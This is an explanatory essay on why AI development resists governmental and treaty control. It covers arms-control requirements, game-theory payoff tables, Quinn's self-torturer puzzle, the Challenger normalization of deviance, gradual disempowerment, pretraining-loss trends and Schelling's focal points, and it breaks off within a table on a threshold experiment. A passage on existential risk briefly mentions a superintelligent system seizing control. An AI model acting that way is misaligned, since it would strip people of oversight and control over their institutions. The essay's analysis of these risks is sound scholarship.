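# Why technologies like AI are hard to control: gradual development, missing bright lines and the benefits that drive adoption

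## What controlling a technology requires

Governments sometimes limit a technology that they consider dangerous. They ban a weapon, license a drug, or agree with a rival that neither will build something. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from large amounts of data to write, program, analyse and act on a computer, is hard to limit. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three leading developers, signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). Their companies have gone on building stronger systems, partly because AI improves in small steps, nobody can point to the step at which it becomes dangerous, and every step benefits the people who use it. Control here means the limits that companies, states and treaties place on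 whether and how fast people develop and use a technology, not the technical methods for supervising an AI system.

A nuclear bomb has in practice one use, and an open-air test produces a flash, a shock wave and fallout that other countries can detect from far away. Talks in 1961 about banning atmospheric tests already referred to "existing means of detection", according to a history from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. An AI model that writes text, by contrast, has thousands of uses. A new version may be slightly better than the last at programming, chemistry and business letters, another follows within weeks or months, and no comparable signal shows which version should worry people.

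### Four requirements

A control regime is a set of rules that limits the development or use of a technology. It needs a defined act to limit, agreement that the act should be limited, a way to detect breaches, and penalties that outweigh the gain from a breach. Much of this thinking comes from the study of arms control.

In wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, according to Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes simplicity as a major advantage. A ban on AI would lack the simplicity of "No gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI. The paper compares "No AI" to 19th-century states declaring "No industrialization". The ideal is a bright line, a boundary so plain that all parties can see whether someone has crossed it and know that the others can see it too. A threshold,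 by contrast, is a level at which danger rises sharply or a rule starts to apply, and a legislature can set a legal threshold at a level where no danger begins.

Whether parties agree to control a technology depends on how they weigh the harm they fear against the benefit they would give up. If they do agree, each needs a way to verify that the others are complying. But inspections that reassure a rival may also show it where to attack. Software makes verification harder, because an autonomous weapon can look just like an ordinary one, and a state could change the program after the inspectors leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile.

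Detecting violations of an agreement achieves little without consequences for the violator. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection will probably not deter a violator who expects the gain from a breach to outweigh the consequences. For example, if a breach brings a gain of 10 that the violator keeps even when caught, and the chance of detection is one in two, the consequences must impose a loss of more than 20 to deter it. The consequences Ikle considered included world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and steps that go beyond restoration. Lamberth and Scharre find that, in practice, states usually comply because they fear that others will respond in kind. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to matter little.

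AI weakens all four supports. It improves in small steps, so no single act stands out for a rule to name, and no one can see a clear point at which it becomes dangerous. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that people may recognise a threshold only after passing it. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to dangerous AI development. Parties who would accept a limit therefore disagree about where to set it, and others doubt that any limit is needed. Meanwhile, each step brings benefits that more and more people have or expect, and a halt would take these away, which makes agreement harder still. A company or state that stops alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, which raises the gain from a breach. Rivals who distrust each other are also slow to open their laboratories, which lowers the chance of catching one. Deterring a breach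 therefore requires a larger penalty, even as the parties become less able to define what a breach is.

### How developers make and release AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a model, a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between units, whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a product. The last two stages are deploying the product and continuing to update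 it. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten. A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch by early 2026.

Models can improve without a new pre-training run. In the year before the report appeared, gains came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Useful and harmful abilities also tend to arrive together, because the same model is used for everything. For example, a system that writes working code can help someone write malicious code.

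Developers release AI models in two main ways. They can keep a model closed, holding its weights (the trained parameters) on their own servers and letting customers send requests to it. Or they can publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Some abilities also spread from closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers.

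Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could barely produce a coherent line of code four years ago and now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. He regards his company's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he believes that biological risks may soon follow. He also recalls that AI seemed about as important as the latest consumer app to people who judged it only by what it could do at the time. Companies are racing to automate AI research itself, as Barnett notes, which could shorten the time between advances.

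### Limits on development, release and use

A regime can fail to control a technology at one point and succeed at another. The international ban on blinding lasers forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind, but doesn't limit the power of lasers. Lamberth and Scharre judge that the ban has succeeded so far.

A limit on AI development stops people from training certain models. In the version Barnett describes, states prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and check one another's compliance. People could still use existing models. A limit on release allows training but keeps a model from the public until it meets a standard. Amodei proposes that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the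 government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. A limit on use leaves the model available but forbids particular uses. Amodei, for example, would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

Barnett argues that training is by far the easiest of these to restrain. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, and no developer can yet prove to a foreign government that every copy is gone.

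A ban on releasing a model does not prevent its theft or restrict how the developer uses it internally, which outsiders generally know little about. Limits on use are weakest when the weights are public and the misuse happens in private, and they work better when the use is visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small, intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, because nobody can tell by looking which ones are intelligent. Acting at the training stage has practical advantages, but it requires governments to agree to stop a model that does not exist yet and whose dangers nobody has observed.

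### Three patterns of incentive

Whether parties keep to a limit also depends on what each can gain by breaking it. The usual terms for describing this come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables for two parties, A and B, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint.

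| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by defecting instead of 3. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both defect and end with 2 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that temptation (here 4) exceeds reward (3), which exceeds punishment (2), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff (1). A promise leaves these payoffs unchanged, but a certain penalty of 2 for defecting reduces the 4 to 2 and the 2 to 0, so each side then does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

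In a trust game, also known as a stag hunt, each party prefers to show restraint if the other does, and to defect if the other defects.

| Trust game | B restrains itself | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Nobody here wants to cheat a partner who is holding back. The trouble is doubt. Defecting brings a sure 3, and restraint brings 4 or nothing, so A should hold back only if it puts the chance that B will do the same above three in four. Good verification could settle the matter without any penalty, which it could not do in a prisoner's dilemma. (Economists also use "trust game" for an unrelated exercise in which one player hands money to another and hopes for some of it back.)

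Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a race can be either, depending on whether a country expects the gains from speeding up alone to outweigh the harm it would face from the shared risks of haste.

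Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself, and it is easiest to see with many parties. Suppose ten states hold 10 units each. Any state can put its units into a common pot, where they triple in value, and all ten then share the pot equally, whether or not they contributed. For AI, a state's contribution would be the growth it forgoes by holding back, and the pot would be the lower risk that everyone enjoys.

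| Payoff to one state | No other state pays | Five others pay | All nine others pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It pays** | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| **It keeps its 10 units** | 10 | 25 | 37 |

A state gets 7 more by keeping its money in every column, yet ten states that all pay get 30 each and ten that all refuse get 10 each. In *The Free Rider Problem*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Cullity lists the conditions under which this incentive arises. A member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, it probably gives up more by contributing than it gets back, and its choice has little effect on theirs. The last condition hardly holds between the United States and China, which watch each other closely, but it describes smaller states and companies better. The entry also distinguishes free riding, where a state benefits from the restraint of others without contributing, from the case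 in which nobody contributes.

### The case that control is mostly not warranted

All three patterns assume that everyone is better off if all show restraint than if all rush. If that is false, failing institutions aren't needed to explain why AI control is weak. AI brings large benefits now and its worst harms are still forecasts, so a sensible political process would let development continue and regulate it lightly, roughly as governments have done. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying that a halt by one country alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

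The argument is strongest when it concerns what rule-makers know. Amodei, who wants binding rules today, concedes that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this with its own voluntary rules, where minor requirements could take up nearly all the effort while some of the largest risks were not on the list. An uninformed rule is not a good one just because waiting is also dangerous. Waiting is dangerous because a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until they are hard to manage, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

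In game theory, the situation this view describes is called Deadlock. Each party prefers to defect whatever the other does, and both are better off when both defect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure. In a single round, two cautious players get 1 each and two reckless players get 2 each, so agreeing to be cautious would leave both worse off. Over the whole race, however, recklessness builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always cautious can expect 59 each, and two who are always reckless can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual caution is therefore better for both once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. That threshold applies only to this game, but whether AI is a Deadlock or a dilemma also depends on the size of a risk that nobody has measured.

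The game also makes the reckless player bear the risk. A real disaster would harm bystanders too, so racing could be in both racers' interest while everyone else has good reason to want them stopped. The two explanations still predict different behaviour among the racers. If control is not warranted, governments would reject a mutual limit even if verification were cheap and perfect. If they would sign under those conditions, the obstacle is that they lack the means of control.

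## Why no single step in a gradual development seems worth stopping

Rivals make restraint harder, but a technology can get out of control without them. A single decision-maker who has no rivals, knows all the facts and dislikes where events are heading can still have a good reason to take each further step. The philosopher Warren Quinn described the best-known version of this problem in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

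### The self-torturer

In a thought experiment, a man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step raises the current too little for him to feel the difference. Once a week he may either leave the dial alone or move it up one setting and collect $10,000. He can never turn it down. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes a further condition that lets the man try out and compare different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to where it was, so he knows what the higher settings feel like when he chooses.

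In the first week he compares 0 with 1, feels no difference and takes the money. For the same reason he moves from 1 to 2, from 300 to 301 and eventually from 999 to 1,000. By then he has $10 million and faces a lifetime of pain, and he would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive. They form a cycle, so the settings can't be ranked from best to worst.

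Quinn thought most people resemble this man, and Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reprints his examples. One more bite of food gives pleasure and doesn't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites do. He saw similar connections between puffs on a cigarette and lung cancer, and between idle moments and wasted lives.

Successive AI models can be nearly as hard to tell apart as settings on the dial. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. From March 2025 to March 2026, nine models held the record, starting with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 and ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. Each new record beat the last by less than three points, and the margins of error were always wide enough that the new model might have been no better than the old one. The last model, though, was clearly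 better than the first. The comparison with the dial applies only to the size of the steps, because everyone agrees that setting 1,000 hurts, while people disagree about whether more capable AI will do harm.

In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006), Chrisoula Andreou extends the puzzle from one man to a group. She argues that a society can ruin its environment even if its members agree on everything, because the damage often consists of many effects that are each negligible. She imagines a community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries whose production releases carcinogens. One more batch makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, so each time the community has a reason to produce it, even though nobody is free riding. If Andreou is right, a treaty that ended all rivalry between AI developers would leave part of the problem unsolved, because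 the developers would still have to decide at which model to stop.

### Choosing where to stop

Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point at the outset and sticking to it. Suppose the man chooses 300, which brings him $3 million. When he gets there, 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000, so he seems to have good reason to go on. Quinn answers that the man should still keep to a reasonable plan if he correctly foresaw all the facts when he made it, and that only new information would justify a change. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that the man can expect to regret giving up his plan, because keeping it is his best protection against sliding further.

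White finds the advice useful but incomplete. A man who never made a plan, and took the money every week believing he would stop in time, breaks no plan when he reaches 1,000, but he has still gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt, even if he adopted none. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose 2012 paper White discusses, find the mistake in the whole pattern of choices. They treat a fairly pain-free life as a vague project, like writing a good book. No particular afternoon's work is necessary to finish the book, but an author who skips every afternoon will never finish it. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he ought to make every advance.

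Other philosophers doubt that there is a puzzle. They reason that if the pain at 1,000 outweighs all the money, then the average step must add more pain than its money makes up for, so at least one step leaves the man worse off even though he cannot feel the difference. Arntzenius and McCarthy reject Quinn's argument along these lines in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). Their reasoning works only if pain comes in amounts that add up, including amounts too small to notice, which Quinn's defenders deny.

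It matters little to a policymaker who is right. All of them want the man to stop well before 1,000, but none can name the setting where he should stop, because if 300 is acceptable then 301 surely is too. A person acting alone can pick a number at random from a sensible range, but several parties have to settle on the same number, which is easier if one stands out as a focal point.

AI developers would find it harder to keep to a planned stopping point than the man in Quinn's puzzle. He can try setting 1,000 before he starts, so nothing he learns later gives him a reason to change his plan. Developers learn something from every release, and they have no way to test a model before someone builds it. A developer who promised in 2023 to stop at a certain level could honestly say in 2026 that the facts had changed, and by Quinn's standard the promise would no longer bind.

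### When small steps form a trap

A series of small steps can still be good overall. Suppose each new version of a program brings benefits worth 10 and does harm worth 4, and the harm from one version doesn't affect the harm from the next. A thousand versions then leave people 6,000 better off, and skipping any one of them would leave people 6 worse off. Much ordinary technical progress is like this, so asking where it will end is not enough reason to stop it.

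The result is different when harm builds up unnoticed. Suppose each step brings a benefit of 1, while the first step does 0.01 of harm and each later step does 0.01 more than the one before. The hundredth step does as much harm as good, and every step after that does more harm than good. By step 199, the total harm equals the total benefit. Someone who measured the harm only at the first step would find that it was one percent of the benefit and carry on.

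Gains and harms may also fall on different people. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the current on a thousand victims by an amount no victim can feel. Together they cause agony, yet each can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. *Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) gives a milder case, in which a visitor strolls across a forbidden lawn at night. One stroll leaves no trace, but many would ruin the garden. A company is in a similar position when it profits from a release while millions of strangers each bear a small part of the risk, even if it wishes nobody harm.

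A loss that wipes out earlier gains makes a trap even when everyone can see the risk. Suppose each step adds one unit and carries a 2 percent chance of losing everything gained so far, which ends the process. After *n* steps a person holds *n* units and can stop. One more step gives *n* + 1 units with a probability of 0.98 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.98 × (*n* + 1) on average. Continuing pays only while

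0.98 × (*n* + 1) > *n*,

which simplifies to *n* < 49. At 49 steps the two sides are equal, and beyond that the expected loss is larger than the gain. The reward for a step and the risk of a step are the same as at the beginning, but there is now more to lose.

| Planned number of steps | Chance of getting there without a loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 60% | 15.1 |
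| 49 | 37% | 18.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 13.3 |
| 200 | 2% | 3.5 |

Someone who ignores the stock at risk sees the same good offer every time, one unit against a 2 percent chance of trouble, so they never stop and eventually lose everything. Even the best plan fails more often than it succeeds, so anyone who dislikes risk would stop well before 49.

The result of the example depends on what a failure would destroy and how the gains grow. If a failure would also destroy what people had before they started, worth 100 units, then the first step is already a mistake, because a 2 percent chance of losing 100 outweighs a gain of 1. If each successful step instead adds 5 percent to the stock, continuing always raises the average result, since 0.98 × 1.05 is about 1.03. After 100 such steps, the average is about 17 times the starting stock, although there is an 87 percent chance that nothing is left. Optimists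 about AI tend to expect compounding gains, while pessimists fear losing everything people had before AI, so they could agree on the risk of each step and still disagree about whether to take it.

### How judgment drifts

People in the example know the exact risk, but in practice people estimate it from experience, so a run of steps without disaster can make the next one look safer than it is.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such series of small steps in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket failed. The designers had expected no damage to these seals. When engineers found that hot gas had eroded one on the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, they investigated, judged the damage tolerable and let the flights continue. Later flights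 came back with more erosion, and the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed their procedures, and in doing so had turned one anomaly after another into the new standard.

The shuttle programme completed 24 flights safely before Challenger was lost on the 25th. Even a shuttle with a 2 percent chance of disaster on every flight would complete 24 in a row about 62 percent of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. They could not have determined who was right from the flight record alone.

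Standards can also slip because new people arrive. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody saw the whole decline. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) looked for it among 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many exhausted fishing grounds as the youngest did.

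With AI, a baseline can shift within a few years. A programmer who started work in 2026 has never worked at a time when AI could barely write a line of code, though by Amodei's account that was true only four years earlier. But getting used to something is not always a mistake. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and few people would now call GPT-2 dangerous. The original standard was too strict, and people were right to drop it. In the shuttle's case the original standard was correct, and the mistake was to accept each new tolerance mainly because the last one had not yet killed anybody.

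### Harm that accumulates across society

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of accumulation to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, but also because these institutions cannot run without them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, because a firm that automates its accounts saves money and a ministry that automates its casework answers citizens sooner.

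These effects then reinforce one another. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens and may write rules that suit the companies, giving them still more influence over politics and culture. People can end up with little say over institutions they once steered, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. By then, lock-in may make it too hard to go back.

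Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk, the more familiar kind, is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk consists of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, which interact and weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. A government that tests each new model for catastrophic abilities might correctly pass every one while the accumulated damage keeps growing.

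Both papers propose a mechanism, but neither measures how far the process has gone. Their arguments depend largely on whether people's influence rests on their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, whose governments need little from their citizens and often give them little say. Norway is also partly funded by oil, and its citizens have kept control of the state, though they had a stable democracy before they had the oil. Retired people in rich democracies still hold a good deal of political power, even though they no longer work. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their case is weaker evidence of what would happen in a society where hardly anyone's work is needed.

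### Learning from small failures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful about gradual change. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but left them time to adapt. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan distinguishes invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods) and diffusion (the spread of those products among users). A new model can appear in a week, but hospitals, courts and factories change their routines only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Since much of the harm arises in use, slow diffusion gives society a chance to notice failures while they are small.

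One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. The market for self-driving cars shows the same process. Uber sold its self-driving division after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its licence to operate in California after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Waymo, which has a better safety record, expanded. They conclude that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb and correct failures, and should be wary of drastic limits on development.

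They have the stronger argument when a failure is visible, people can trace its cause, and enough of them survive with enough time to act on it. Regulators who stopped a technology before anyone had used it would also have little evidence on which to base their rules, as Amodei concedes. But the hopeful case depends on those conditions. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a failure for anyone to investigate, and a loss that wipes out everything leaves nobody to apply the lesson. The self-torturer can feel at setting 500 that he has gone too far, but he cannot turn the dial back. The shuttle engineers had small failures to study on flight after flight and took them as evidence that the design was tolerable.

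### Whether AI progress is still gradual

Both the trap and the chance to learn assume that the steps remain small. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that put this in doubt. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the most informative sign of progress is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before developers refine it. Researchers call this measure pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions.

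*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and researchers look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. OpenAI did this with code from its own software that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, from 2022, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model scored about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47.

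Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came in a few months. On behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

It is unclear how far to trust that break. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the lines. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small sample of text.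 In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the break reflects a company catching up, and the pace should slow once it has used up the backlog. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which is harder to explain by a backlog at OpenAI alone.

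The loss also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. The loss doesn't account for this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, progress looked nearly flat when measured by loss but rapid on the capability index.

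The reverse happened in 2026. The loss plunged, but according to Techkoll neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching break. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they work through a problem in a long written answer, and that doing this better raises test scores without changing the loss. Earlier speed-ups did show in the scores. Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined, around the time that models began to reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, argues that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025, with fairly steady progress before and after. On the capability indexes, AI has therefore moved faster but still in small steps.

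Small improvements in a model can also bring large changes in what people can do with it. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model gives the correct next token a chance of about one in two. Neither level stands out on the loss scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that two models released in late 2025 were only incrementally better than their predecessors but seemed to have crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. It can even be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. In *AI is dramatically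 accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which the company said it "may imminently meet".

Faster progress would make each step easier to notice. A self-torturer who had to turn the dial by a hundred settings at a time would feel the difference and might refuse, and a sudden jump in what AI can do might alarm people in the same way. But faster progress would also shorten the time in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn. If a hospital needed a year to discover that a tool misses most of the patients it should flag, the developer would already have replaced the model several times.

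## Why cooperation needs a visible line

Even when governments or companies all want to stop, they have to stop at the same place, and each has to believe the others will. Rivals often can't talk freely, or don't believe what they hear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked how such parties manage to agree.

### Focal points in bargaining and war

Suppose two people can keep $100 if, without speaking, they both write down the same way of dividing it. They will probably write 50-50. A split of 53-47 would work equally well if both chose it, but neither has any reason to expect the other to. An option like 50-50 is a focal point, meaning it stands out enough that each person expects the other to choose it and to expect the same of them.

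Schelling thought that focal points also shape bargains between people who can talk. Each side would usually rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. A side that wants to hold firm therefore needs a place where its opponent will believe it means to stop, though the argument for stopping there may be no stronger than "If not here, where?" Someone who lowers their demand from 60 percent to 50 can hold out there, but at 49 the opponent will expect them to keep conceding. Similarly, a retreating army can make a stand at a river because both commanders can see that there is no equally obvious place to stop behind it.

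Countries can limit a war in this way even while they are fighting it. Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War. A rule that allowed some gas, such as only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, might have been fairer. But it would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, and enemies who could only guess at each other's intentions would have had to guess the same answers. Using no gas at all avoided these questions. Schelling did not think the restraint was explained by the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which had already outlawed chemical weapons in war. In a later passage, reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he wrote that the treaty gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose, and that only the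 threat of gas in return enforced it.

Nuclear weapons were a harder case. By the late 1950s engineers had made them small enough for ground troops to use, and some strategists called them just another kind of artillery. Schelling accepted that physics no longer set them clearly apart, but he argued that a tradition of not using them was enough to do so. He also thought that "none" became a more important limit as nuclear weapons grew more varied, because their sizes, targets and means of delivery now varied so continuously that no other limit stood out. He imagined a contest in which people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, as detailed as they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that anyone who wrote a complicated limit would match few others, if any.

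### What makes a line hold

Schelling expected limits to last if they differed in kind from the alternatives. In Korea the two sides could recognise a river, a coast, or the difference between atomic and other weapons, but they could hardly have agreed on a maximum size of atomic bomb. In Indochina the United States gave the French equipment but sent no troops. Schelling thought that it could have added air support and still have persuaded its enemies that it would go no further, but that sending a few ground troops would not have shown them how many more might follow.

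A bright line also works because a breach in plain sight is hard to ignore. If a patrol strays over a border and only the defender notices, the defender can let it go. But if an army crosses in full view, a defender who does nothing appears, even to the attacker, to accept that its territory is open to attack. The defender may therefore have to respond strongly even to a small breach, and because both sides know this beforehand, they have a reason to stay behind the line.

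They also have reason to fear the line failing, because they might not find another in time and the other limits in the war would look weaker. Schelling therefore doubted that a country could use nuclear weapons once, where they were convenient, and then count on mutual restraint in the next war. In a preface written twenty years later, he was thankful that nobody had yet tested this.

A limit of "none" was still possible for gas and nuclear weapons, but it no longer is for AI as a whole, because people already use AI for thousands of ordinary purposes. A limit on how capable a model may be, like a limit on the size of a bomb, could be set at many levels, with no obvious place to stop. Some narrower rules about AI are as simple as "no gas", such as a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. However, an outsider would find a breach of that rule much harder to see than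 a cloud of gas.

### How an uncertain threshold changes the incentives

The enemies Schelling described could choose their own line. In other cases the danger threshold is a fact of nature, and the parties have to work out how much restraint will keep them from crossing it. How much each party stands to gain from restraint then depends on how precisely they know the threshold.

Suppose a group must contribute a certain number of units to avoid a disaster. A member loses *c* for each unit they give, and every member loses *L* if the group falls short. When everyone knows the threshold and the group is one unit short, giving that unit saves the giver from losing *L*, so with *L* = 15 and *c* = 1, any member would gladly give it. But if the others have given nothing, a single unit won't prevent the disaster. This makes the situation a trust game, in which a member who expects no help will not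 start contributing.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of *W* units. Within that range, one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, so it is worth only *L*/*W* to its giver. If *W* is 100, the giver gains 15/100, or 0.15, from a unit that costs 1. A member who cares only about their own result therefore keeps the unit, whatever the others do. This turns the trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, because in a group of ten each member would have gained 0.15 from the unit, or 1.50 altogether, which is more than it costs.

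Giving is worthwhile as long as *L*/*W* is greater than *c*, so the change comes when *W* reaches *L*/*c*, here 15. The members can fear the disaster just as much on either side of that point.

### Testing the prediction with poker chips

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). The students played in 40 groups of ten, and the instructions did not mention the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot, enough for ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip in the pot paid each member of the group €0.05, regardless of who had bought it. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20 per player.

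Before buying any chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to keep to them. Each group then played one of four versions. In two of them, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other two, a computerised spinning wheel chose a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had contributed. In one version of each pair, the wheel set the loss at between €10 and €20.

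| Threshold | Loss per player | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
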